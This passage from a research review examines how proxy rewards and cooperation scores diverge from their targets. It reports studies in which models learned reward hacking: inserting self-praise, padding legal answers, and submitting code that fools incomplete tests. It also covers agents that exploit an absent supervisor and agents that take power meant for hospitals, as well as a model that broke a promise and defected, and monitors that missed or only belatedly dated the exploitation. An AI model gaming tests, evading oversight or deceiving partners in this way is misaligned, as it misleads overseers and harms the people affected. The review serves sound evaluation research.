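The timing was related to each feature's odds ratio in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. This ratio is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer did. If 20% of successes and 30% of failures contain the feature, the ratio is 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58.

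| Task | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, a higher odds ratio always went with an earlier onset, probably because training on good answers also reinforces the features that tend to accompany them. If a feature is more common in bad answers, as self-praise was, its bonus must first offset a penalty. There were only six runs, but the order stayed the same in the runs that Wang and colleagues repeated with larger and smaller bonuses.

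This makes early agreement less reassuring than it looks. The model first exploited the flaws that conflicted least with good work, and such flaws are hard to notice while the scores still agree. In the self-praise case, the model trained for more than 450 steps before it exploited a flaw in the proxy, so a researcher who stopped checking at step 400 would have found nothing wrong.

The damage also varied between models. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The model that learned to insert particular words scored 44.4, so it lost most of that gain but was still slightly better than the untrained model. The self-praising model dropped to 36.1, well below the untrained model.

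### Runs without early agreement

In some experiments, the proxy and its target did not agree even early in training. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a weighted sum of three surface features, converted to z-scores: citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3). It did not measure whether the answer was right.

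The true reward, which was recorded but not used for training, was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. It stayed near zero throughout training, averaging 0.03 in the second half, while the proxy averaged 1.02 over the same period.

Accuracy collapsed during training even though the true reward stayed roughly flat. Before training, the model answered 90% of the test questions and got 50% of all questions right, for a true reward of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Afterwards it answered 10.9% and got 7.2% right, for a true reward of about 0.04. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points while the true reward fell by only 0.06, because the formula scores no answer higher than a wrong one. Accuracy began to fall early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy rose.

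Longer answers caused much of the damage, even though length had a small weight in the proxy. The proxy rewarded longer answers up to about 308 words, but the model had to stop after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its instructions were to give the yes or no verdict at the end. As the answers grew to fill the limit, the verdict was often cut off. Based on the published averages, the extra length added only about 0.4 to the proxy score, less than a third of the score's rise between step 15 and the second half of training.

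Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned not to answer or was cut off before it could. They also used only one training run. The experiment is good evidence that a proxy can rise while accuracy collapses, but weak evidence about how a model with room to finish its answers would behave.

The score that Sahoo and Shenk designed to detect the problem also failed. It combined the same three features with different weights and scaling, and it depended almost entirely on length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, where it could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

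Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a gap between observed reward and what the designer wanted in models that had received no training on the task. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small mazes from 2017, into text. In some mazes, the agent's observed reward differs from a hidden reward that reflects the designer's intent. In "Absent Supervisor", for instance, a shortcut brings a visible penalty only while a supervisor is watching. In "Tomato Watering", an agent can make all the plants look watered without watering them.

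| Model | Absent Supervisor: observed | Hidden | Tomato Watering: observed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

These gaps do not mean the same thing. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward is 13 to 17 points too high for every model, but it ranks all four correctly. In Tomato Watering, it ranks them in exactly the reverse order. (Three of the four hidden scores there are close together, so only the last-place observed score of Qwen3-235B-Instruct, the model with the best hidden score, is a clear reversal.)

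The prompts showed the models the maze and the possible moves but not the goal, so some of the failures may reflect confusion. In a maze where the agent should complete laps, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal raised its hidden reward from −9 to 22. Confusion can also look like good behaviour. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward for not avoiding an off-switch, but it had mistaken the switch for an item to collect.

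All four models had already gone through their developers' training, which may have included many other proxies. The smaller Qwen2.5 models that Çağatan and Zhao tested initially performed poorly on both rewards and showed no such gap. Training on the observed reward then created one. In the lap maze, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to collect reward by stepping back and forth. Their observed reward reached about 22, while their hidden reward ended near zero, compared with the roughly 50 available for completing laps.

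The target sometimes rose even as the gap between it and the proxy widened. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward (the target) rose to about 25 while its observed reward (the proxy) rose to about 40.

### What decides the timing

The quality of the proxy has the clearest effect. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, which differed only in the judge, HealthBench scores peaked and then declined only with the weak judge. Each condition had only one run, so some of the difference could be luck, but it fits older evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

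Making the trained model more capable has mixed effects. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points each time, much as it had with 7 billion. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the largest model kept the most of its progress. The 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 10% below its peak in medicine and 25% below in science. For the models with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters, the drop was 17% to 18% in medicine and 32% to 34% in science.

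But a model can exploit a flaw only if it is capable enough. In CHERRL, the model could produce the rewarded layout on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Once exploitation of the layout began, it spread much more slowly. The small models in the gridworlds were too weak to show a gap until they had trained. Capability speeds up the discovery of some exploits and makes honest improvement easier. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

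Distance from the starting policy helps to locate the peak for a given method and proxy. It isn't a safety limit that developers can carry from one project to another. Penalising KL divergence doesn't necessarily change the outcome either. In the 2022 experiments, a policy with a penalty had the same gold reward at a given distance as a policy without one, so the penalty worked like early stopping. (The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.)

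Counting training steps is even less reliable. The gold score peaked or exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in these experiments, which used different models, tasks and learning algorithms. A decline can also reverse. In the experiment by Perolat and colleagues, the apple harvest recovered after collapsing for hundreds of episodes, and no rubric run lasted long enough to rule out a similar recovery.

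### Can the break be forecast?

The proxy score alone does not show when it has diverged from the target. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at or just before the last checkpoint, whether or not the panel's score had already peaked. Other training statistics can be equally uninformative. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a model's accuracy in predicting preferences and the quality of its summaries.

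Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt, then calculate the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the *self-internalization gap*, shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

Within each run, this signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's. That is useful for deciding when to stop training, but 100 steps is a wide margin for the weak-judge medical run, which peaked on HealthBench at step 200. A peak is also visible only after training has passed it. The signal measures quality as the rubric defines it, so it would not have revealed the losses in correctness and conciseness that appeared when the panel judged without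 the rubric.

Wang and colleagues built an automated investigator that searches the training logs for the onset of exploitation without being told which bias they planted. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference date in five of six runs and 82 steps late in the other. A simpler monitor that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six. But the investigator compares early answers with late ones, so it can date the onset only after exploitation has begun.

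A signal that comes before visible exploitation would be more valuable. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report one in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the gold. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12 as the model increasingly submitted programs that passed the incomplete tests without solving the problem.

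At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model a finished program and asked whether it solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests and what the tests did not check. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5, producing a score called PRIME, after the paper's title. The model improved first at judging correctness, then at predicting whether the program would pass, and then at identifying gaps in the tests, all before exploitation became sustained. When a checkpoint had a high PRIME score but little visible exploitation, heavy exploitation followed later in training.

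Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the network's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these directions reduced exploitation while mostly preserving programming skill, which suggests that the score reflects something involved in the exploitation, not just a side effect of longer training. When the researchers switched to rewarding genuine solutions, exploitation subsided but the PRIME score stayed high. Exploitation quickly returned once they restored the faulty tests.

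The warning comes before sustained exploitation, but may not come before the first instance. In one example from the paper, the model solved a sorting problem without exploiting the tests at step 20, but by step 40 it submitted a program that fooled the tests and apparently believed the program was correct. The score also depends on someone grading the model's replies, which requires knowing what the tests fail to check. That is realistic for programming, where a more complete set of tests can exist, but researchers usually don't know which checks are missing from a measure of cooperativeness.

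Even without a reliable forecast, developers can measure a gold score at regular intervals, save every checkpoint and go back to the best one. Measuring every 20 steps, as Yang and colleagues did, would have revealed both of their peaks soon after they occurred. But this method protects only the target that the gold score measures. In the medical run with the strong judge, developers following the panel's rubric score would have kept training almost to the end, yet the same panel without the rubric preferred the starting model.

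## Do cooperation and competition scores measure what they are named after?

Some cooperation and competition scores never measured their targets, even before training. In several cases this is clear from the formula, which measures something other than what the score is named after.

### A contest with no reason to fight

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how written rules for cooperative agents hold up against opponents. They adapted a grid game that some of them had used earlier to evolve such rules. Two groups of three agents, Blue and Red, shared an eight-by-eight grid for 40 turns. Each group had its own building projects, and no agent could see who belonged to which group. There was no Overseer to eliminate anyone, but agents could attack or steal.

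Blue kept the best cooperative rules from the earlier search. Red started with rules for sabotage and hoarding. A program then rewrote Red's rules over 30 generations to raise Red's own Stability Score, 0.5·P + 0.3·V − 0.2·C. Productivity (P) and survival (V) now measured only Red, and conflict (C) counted only attacks within the group, because attacking the other side was legitimate in this version.

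Red's score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 by generation 7 and then stayed between 0.49 and 0.60. Blue's score stayed between 0.65 and 0.73 throughout. The correlation between the two scores was only +0.088, and their sum ranged from 1.09 to 1.31. The agents intended as attackers had learned to gather resources and build.

Every term in Red's formula describes Red, so if Red ruined Blue's project, Blue's score would fall and Red's would stay the same. Red could still gain by stealing wood it needed, but Blue's loss added nothing to Red's score. A search for high scores therefore would not favour the sabotage.

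Kumar and colleagues fixed this by having the search maximise a group's own score minus its opponent's. Killing one of Blue's three agents lowers Blue's survival by a third, which now adds 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 to Red's result. With this target, Blue's score fell to 0.54 in generation 10, lower than at any point in the first run. The damage was greater when both groups evolved at once. The sum of the two scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.79 in the seven generations listed in the appendix, but had never been below 1.09 before.

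These figures also show that the correlation was weak evidence of the original problem. The researchers reasoned that in a true contest the scores would be negatively correlated and have a roughly constant sum. But both sides can lose at once, because fighting destroys things. In those seven generations of real fighting, the sum varied by more than 1, and the two scores correlated at about +0.6. Seven generations is a small sample, but by that test the real fighting looks less like a contest than the failed version did. The formula is better evidence of the problem, because it contains no term for the opponent.

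Rewarding Red for outscoring Blue didn't help it do so, either. Against the same Blue rules, Red was on average 0.27 behind when the search maximised Red's lead over Blue. When the search maximised only Red's own score, Red was never more than 0.24 behind from generation 7 on. Each figure comes from a single run that tested every set of rules in only two games, so this could be luck. Building may also have been the better way to keep up.

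A score difference is also flawed because it credits Red for Blue's confusion as well as for Red's own attacks. An opponent can reduce a group's productivity and survival only to zero, so a group's score can be negative only if it attacks its own members, which is an easy mistake when nobody can see who is on which side. In one experiment Blue's score fell to −0.367, although the lowest value the printed formula allows is −0.2. The friendly-fire term may not have been capped at 1 as described.

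### Working backwards from the score

The same paper's public goods game had six agents, again split into Blue and Red, who could contribute to a common pool for 20 rounds or pay to punish someone. Here P is "pool utilization" and C is the rate of free-riding within the group. Nobody can die, so V is always 1 and every group receives 0.3 for survival. That leaves

S = 0.3 + 0.5·P − 0.2·C

which runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Blue's first rules called for generous contributions and the punishment of free-riders. Red's called for contributions of at most 15% and for lying about them. After 30 generations both groups scored about 0.78, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a near-parity equilibrium.

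The published tables don't include the components of these scores, but arithmetic limits their possible values. If S is 0.78, then productivity (P) and free-riding (C) must satisfy P = 0.96 + 0.4·C, so productivity was at least 0.96 and free-riding was at most 0.1. Both groups were close to the top of the scale, where they would be level whether they were competing hard or not at all.

The formula supports the second reading because it rewarded Red for using the pool and penalised it for free-riding, so a search for high scores would tend to turn free-riders into contributors. The researchers attribute the result to the shared pool and Blue's punishment of free-riders, both of which may also have mattered. Final scores were much the same when they set the pool multiplier to 1.2, 2 or 3, but this doesn't separate the explanations, because the maximum possible score is 0.8 in every case.

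The paper warns that the score does not directly measure the contribution rate. The warning matters more in another run, where the search rewarded Red only for lowering Blue's score, and Blue averaged 0.198. If the formula is as printed, that score means C = 0.51 + 2.5·P, where C is the free-riding rate within Blue and P is productivity. Free-riding was then at least 0.51 and productivity at most about 0.2, so the group labelled "cooperators" had largely stopped cooperating. Perhaps they were right to, since Red's starting rules were never to contribute and to punish only cooperators. A low score does not show whether a group gave up after being exploited or never meant to contribute.

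Red's scores in that run make no sense as measures of cooperation. Red's rules began with "never contribute", yet its five listed scores are between 0.78 and 0.82, which would require nearly full productivity and hardly any free-riding. Three of them are above the maximum of 0.8. Red's reward was one minus Blue's score, and all five scores are within 0.01 of that value, so the column may contain Red's reward, measured in separate games.

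### One formula in three games

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, used the Stability Score to compare rules that agents wrote and voted on with rules that an outside search evolved. They ran the comparison in three games, with the same weights but different contents. The definitions in the appendix are:

| Component | Grid game | Public goods game | Trading game |
|---|---|---|---|
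| Productivity | Progress on building projects | Average wealth, as a share of what full contribution would earn | Progress towards each trader's goal |
| Survival | Share of agents alive at the end | Same | Same |
| Conflict | Attacks and thefts, divided by ten | Share of all tokens spent on punishment | Share of offers that were deceptive or rejected |

The main text instead defines conflict as free-riding within a team in both the public goods and trading games. For public goods, this is close to the opposite of the punishment definition. If nobody contributes and nobody punishes, conflict is at its maximum under the free-riding definition and zero under the punishment definition. The instructions to the search program used punishment, while the public goods game in *Constitutional Arms Races* used free-riding, so "conflict" means different things across these games.

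The highest possible *Stability* Score also changes. In the public goods and trading games, the Overseer's eliminations again limit survival's contribution to 0.1 and the whole score to 0.6. The grid game now lasted 80 turns, long enough for the Overseer to eliminate everyone, so survival was zero in every run and the score could not exceed 0.5. One society with evolved rules reached that maximum, despite having no survivors, by completing both projects without any fighting.

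In the public goods game, eliminations also lower productivity, because eliminated players stop earning. The group has six players for the first ten rounds, then five, four and three for ten rounds each, which makes 180 player-rounds out of a possible 240. Even if everyone always contributes everything, productivity reaches only 0.75, and the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475. The evolved rules averaged 0.472, close to this maximum. Full contribution by everyone would score 0.8 in the arms-race version.

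Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier on the pool from 1.5 to 0.75 without changing the evolved rules. Every ten tokens in the pool now returned only 7.5 in total, so contributing made the group poorer. The evolved rules still required everyone to contribute ten tokens a round. Groups using them scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for groups that voted on their own rules and 0.513 for groups with no rules.

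The agents that gave the most therefore ranked last. That ranking is wrong if cooperativeness means willingness to give. If it means doing what is good for the group, the ranking is correct, but the score also depends on whether the agents, or whoever wrote their rules, understood the game.

### Does punishment belong under conflict?

Punishing free-riders can sustain cooperation by making free-riding less profitable. In the public goods game, spending one token on punishment removes three from the target. The evolved rules told agents to contribute ten tokens every round and to spend one token punishing a player who had contributed less. No group that voted on its rules adopted anything similar, and Niranjani and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in performance.

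Their own figures allow a check. When the multiplier is 1, contributions neither create nor destroy wealth, so the group can become poorer only through punishment. Each token spent on it removes four tokens from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target. From the published productivity figures, one can work out that groups with no rules spent about 58 tokens per game on punishment, and groups that voted on rules spent about 11. Groups with the evolved rules spent almost none. (The tables give conflict as zero in all these runs, but the published scores are slightly too low for that, by about the amount that this punishment would explain.)

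The agents with a rule to punish hardly ever punished, while those with no rules punished most. The threat of punishment alone may have kept agents contributing. But the evolved rules also required every agent to contribute ten tokens, and agents that just followed that rule would have produced the same result. Rerunning the games without the punishment rule would show whether it mattered.

Useful punishment can still raise the score under this formula. With a multiplier of 1.5, one token of punishment lowers the score by about 0.00064. If it leads one free-rider to contribute ten tokens in a single later round, the group gains five tokens, which raises the score by about 0.00069. About 87% of the reduction from punishment comes from the lost wealth, which productivity already counts, and the conflict term penalises the same event a second time.

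Leaving punishment out of the conflict term would avoid the double counting, but it would also hide whether agents punish contributors or free-riders, which matters for cooperativeness. Red's rules in the arms-race study were to punish only contributors. This is the same action as punishing free-riders, but it has the opposite effect on cooperation. Counting the two separately would give more information about the agents than any single weight on punishment.

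The trading game has a similar problem, since refusing a bad offer counts as conflict. Under the evolved rules for that game, traders were to reject an offer only if they couldn't supply what it asked for. Such a trader would accept even a terrible offer if it could supply its side, and the score would record less conflict even though the trader was being compliant rather than cooperative.

### When talk counts as help

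In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a language model in a 13-turn survival game. Each agent uses one unit of power per turn. It can draw from a small shared battery, give power to another agent or take power from a grid that, according to the prompt, supplies hospitals and homes. It can also use a turn to talk or to invite others to meet.

Their "combined prosocial rate" is

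(transfers of power + messages and invitations) / turns survived

with both parts summed over the four agents. A message therefore counts as much as a gift. Llama 3.3 70B never transferred any power in the standard version of the game, whether power was scarce or plentiful, yet its rate was between 0.42 and 0.51. When power was scarce, GPT-4o-mini made the most transfers of the 11 models, an average of 1.6 per game, and its rate was only about 0.25.

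There is a case for counting messages, because agents can use them to arrange to be in the same room, which a transfer requires, and to agree on how to share the battery. In the scarcest setting, the battery held exactly enough for everyone to survive. But on average, only 67.5% of the agents in Llama's talkative groups survived.

The two researchers also tested a system that describes feelings to the agent. The agent's next prompt includes a statement of guilt after it takes power from the grid, and a statement of satisfaction after it gives or receives power. They report that this raised cooperative behaviour by over 1,000%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash with scarce power, the "prosocial score" rose from 0.2 to 10.94. That figure equals the 10.90 messages per game plus the 0.04 transfers per turn in their results table, so the score appears to add a per-game count to a per-turn rate. Messages account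 for nearly all of the increase.

The system did have an effect that doesn't depend on this sum. Transfers rose from zero to 2.3 per game, and the number of times agents took power from the grid fell from 36 to 8.2.

Adding the quantities in this way can even reverse a comparison. Mohammadi and Yavari also tried a simpler method, which was to describe the feelings in the prompt from the start. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 72B with plentiful power. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages:

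| Method | Messages per game | Transfers per game | Messages per game plus transfers per turn | Combined rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings described after the act | 14.0 | 1.0 | 14.02 | 0.29 |
| Feelings described from the start | 8.5 | 19.4 | 8.87 | 0.53 |

The second method produced 19 times as many transfers but scored lower in the fourth column. Expressing both quantities per turn corrects the order here, but Llama's rate shows that it doesn't solve the problem in general.

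A count of transfers is closer to the target than a count of messages, but evaluators still need to check where the power came from. Some agents whose prompts described the feelings from the start planned to take power from the hospitals and then give some away to ease their guilt, which the researchers call "transactional morality". The gift raises the prosocial rate even though the agent took the power from people who needed it.

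### Cooperative, or good at the game?

An agent can also cooperate for most of a game because it benefits from cooperating. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1, both of which knew when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds, giving it a cooperation rate of 90%, and defected in the tenth, when GPT-5.1 could no longer retaliate.

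A purely selfish player that understood the game could have a cooperation rate of 90%. Suppose it plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating in every round earns 30 points and defecting in every round earns 14. Cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, which is the most any strategy can get.

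Xie and colleagues try to separate such cases by scoring an agent's actions, stated reasons and messages to others. Fixed rules score the actions, and another language model judges the reasons and messages. In the Kimi game, the behaviour score was 95 out of 100 in the first three rounds and 93 in the next six. Over the same period, the rating for self-interest in Kimi's stated reasons rose from 34 to 63, then reached 94 in the last round. The rating for cooperative tone fell only from 91 to 86 before the defection, so someone who looked only at actions or tone would have had little warning.

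These ratings call for caution because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. The researchers accept this and treat the ratings as a measure of the stated reasoning, not of hidden motives. The diagnosis in one of their sample reports, "strategic cooperation" instead of "intrinsic cooperativeness", is therefore only a reasonable suspicion. The stronger evidence in that report is a broken promise that anyone can check in the log. In round 9 the agent wrote that it would keep cooperating to the end, and in round 10 it defected.

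Skill can distort a cooperation score in both directions. An agent that wants to share a lake's fish fairly may still wipe them out because it miscalculated the safe catch, while a selfish agent may calculate correctly and preserve the stock because it wants more fish next month. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, has also raised the problem of mistaking skill for cooperativeness.

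M3-Bench's behaviour scores openly mix cooperation with success. Depending on the game, they can include payoffs and wins as well as cooperation rates. One of the 24 games is a simplified form of poker, in which players win at each other's expense, so GPT-5.1's behaviour score of 90 there presumably reflects good play. Xie and colleagues call what they measure "social competence" and don't claim that higher scores are always better, so the name is fair. The average over all the games doesn't measure cooperativeness alone, because it also counts winning at poker.

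The benchmark also reports how closely the three kinds of score agree, and the researchers suggest choosing agents with close agreement where safety matters. But close agreement doesn't show goodwill, because an agent that thinks selfishly, announces its selfish plans and carries them out is also consistent.

### Replacing the agent with a selfish one

Barnett, Wantlin and Adams propose a way to avoid confusing cooperation with skill. They compare an agent's effect with the effect a self-interested agent would have had in its place, so the agent gets no credit for cooperation that self-interest alone would have produced.

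A simple version runs the game twice, once with the agent and once with a replacement that tries only to maximise its own earnings, and keeps everything else the same. It then subtracts the other players' total earnings in the second run from their total in the first.

Suppose an agent plays a public goods game with three others. Each player starts with ten units, the pot is doubled and split equally, and the other three contribute everything. If the agent also contributes everything, the others earn 60 in total. A selfish replacement would contribute nothing, and the others would earn 45. The agent's score is the difference, 15, which is how much more the others earn because the agent isn't selfish.

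In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, the calculation looks like this:

| The agent's play | Agent's points | Partner's points | Difference from a selfish replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in all ten rounds | 30 | 30 | +3 |
| Cooperates nine times, then defects | 32 | 27 | 0 |
| Defects in all ten rounds | 14 | 9 | −18 |

An agent that cooperates nine times and then defects scores zero, because a skilled selfish agent would have done the same. An agent that cooperates throughout scores only 3, because most of its cooperation was also in its own interest and it made a sacrifice only in the last round.

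The method has to assume that the replacement is as capable as the agent and differs only in its goals, as the third row shows. An agent that always defects is no more selfish than its replacement, but it earns 14 points when it could have earned 32, so it may only be worse at the game. Its negative score looks like hostility because the replacement is more skilled. In poker the error goes the other way, because a bad player loses money to the others and so appears generous. Researchers may be able to make an equally capable replacement when they train both agents themselves. This is much harder for a finished language model, because nobody has a selfish copy of it with the same abilities.

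The score also depends on how the partner would have reacted to different play. Suppose the partner always cooperates. A selfish replacement would defect in every round and leave the partner with nothing, so an agent that cooperates nine times and then defects scores +27. Both players' moves are identical to those in the game against tit-for-tat, where the agent scored zero. The score therefore can't be calculated from the log alone. Someone has to rerun the game with the replacement or know the partner's strategy.

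Even then, the agent may have cooperated only because it wrongly expected retaliation if it didn't. In that case, the +27 is an accurate measure of the agent's effect but not of its disposition. The method also relies on the others' points representing what is good for them, which is a safe assumption in a matrix game but less so in a simulated society.

The failed contest between Red and Blue provides a comparison of this kind. In the first run, the search rewarded Red only for its own score, and Blue scored between 0.65 and 0.73, which is roughly how it does beside a self-interested neighbour. When the search rewarded Red for the difference in scores, Blue fell below 0.65 in four of the seven listed generations, with a low of 0.54. The second Red was therefore somewhat harmful to Blue compared with a selfish neighbour, at least some of the time. The Stability Score for Red alone could not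 have shown this, because the harm appears only in what happened to Blue.

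## Does correlation with other measures show that a score is valid?

Few evaluators can rerun a game with a selfish agent in place of the one being tested. It is easier to give the same agents several tests and see which results correlate. Psychologists have long checked their tests this way, because they can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly.

A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with other tests of the same property, and *discriminant validity* if they agree much less with tests of other properties. It has *predictive validity* if its results predict later performance. For example, a good cooperation score would rank agents roughly as other cooperation tests do, would not rank them by their skill at arithmetic, and would predict which agents will share food in future games. All three kinds of validity provide evidence about *construct validity*, the degree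 to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure.

### Two traits and two methods

Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests measure the same trait or because they use the same method. If some language models agree with almost any statement, they will score high on every questionnaire that asks for agreement. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating these explanations by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

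Suppose cooperation and competition are each measured by a questionnaire and by play in a game. Every score has variance 1, of which a share t comes from the trait, a share m from the method and the rest from noise. If the traits, methods and noise are all independent, measures of the same trait by different methods correlate at t, and measures of different traits by the same method correlate at m. Measures that share neither trait nor method don't correlate. The first column of numbers below uses t = 0.6 and m = 0.2, and the second uses t = 0.1 and m = 0.7.

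| Measures compared | Mostly trait | Mostly method |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: questionnaire and game | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Competition: questionnaire and game | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Questionnaire: cooperation and competition | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Game: cooperation and competition | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Cooperation questionnaire and competition game | 0 | 0 |
| Competition questionnaire and cooperation game | 0 | 0 |

Campbell and Fiske's main rules are that the same-trait correlations in the first two rows should be clearly above zero and higher than all the others. The first column follows this pattern. In the second column, an agent's answers about cooperation predict its answers about competition far better than they predict whether it cooperates in a game.

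A researcher who compared the cooperation questionnaire only with another cooperation questionnaire would miss the problem, because measures that share both trait and method correlate at t + m, which is 0.8 in both columns.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the rules to six personality traits in characters played by language models. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlated at 0.73 on average, and the correlation was clearly above zero in 99% of the 360 comparisons. But only 68% passed all the rules. Respectfulness passed every time, while the measures often failed to distinguish creative imagination and intellectual curiosity from other traits.

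The rules also assume that the traits are distinct. If cooperation and competition were opposite ends of one scale, they would have a strong negative correlation under any good method. A failure to separate them would then be evidence about the traits rather than a flaw in the tests.

### How often developers check

Many developers of AI benchmarks don't publish even the simplest of these comparisons. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their team of 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

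Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard was low, since developers only had to suggest that their design better captured what users want. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for a similar property, which is the least that convergent validity requires. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a difference between two models is real or noise.

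The review also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks defined the property they were meant to measure as a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such abilities separately, although they accept that a combined measure can help when no single measure is adequate.

These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers with two expert reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences.

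### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked convergence and discrimination by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They kept the 48 benchmarks that separated the models well and gave reliable rankings. They labelled each one with the concept its creators claimed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and then compared the rankings.

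Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed with each other, but mostly failed to distinguish one capability from another. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, but a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as well. Safety benchmarks with the same label (refusal, bias or detection of unsafe content) frequently had correlations near or below zero with each other.

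A low correlation between two benchmarks doesn't show which one is flawed, or whether either is. Two bias benchmarks may measure different kinds of bias, both worth knowing about. For some benchmarks, though, the pattern of correlations suggests a particular mistake, such as measuring reasoning ability along with bias. BBQ, a test of social bias, might ask which of two people who go to the gym, a man and a woman, is strong, when the passage doesn't say. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

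They also found the pattern in the table's second column. Gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark agreed more than gender bias scores from different benchmarks. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement better (regression coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138). When they divided the formats into just two groups, grading by a language model and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. But the benchmarks were not designed to cover every concept in every format, so the regression may not fully separate the effects of format and concept.

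The treatment of opposites is less convincing. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so their rankings on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks are strongly negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues conclude that the two concepts need separate scales, because these predicted the models' answers better than one shared scale. But their shared scale can't represent an inverse relation unless they first reverse one of the benchmarks, which they mention doing only for privacy and unsafe behaviour. A single scale from permissive to cautious might therefore fit both concepts. Any pair of scores called "cooperation" and "competition" might also fit a single scale.

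These comparisons don't suit composites by convention, because their components need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition.

### Taking out model size

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, which can make unrelated tests appear to measure the same thing. If two scores each correlate at 0.7 with model size and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Desai and colleagues did not remove general ability from their comparisons, so it may explain some of the agreement among their capability benchmarks.

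Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate models' ability from their size and from the quirks of particular tests. He used the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After he subtracted what size alone predicted for each task, the average fell to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement between tasks but left much of it unexplained.

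In his model, each hidden ability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters. Each task score then depends on a weighted sum of the abilities plus an error specific to that task. Before fitting it, he transformed every score into a multiple of

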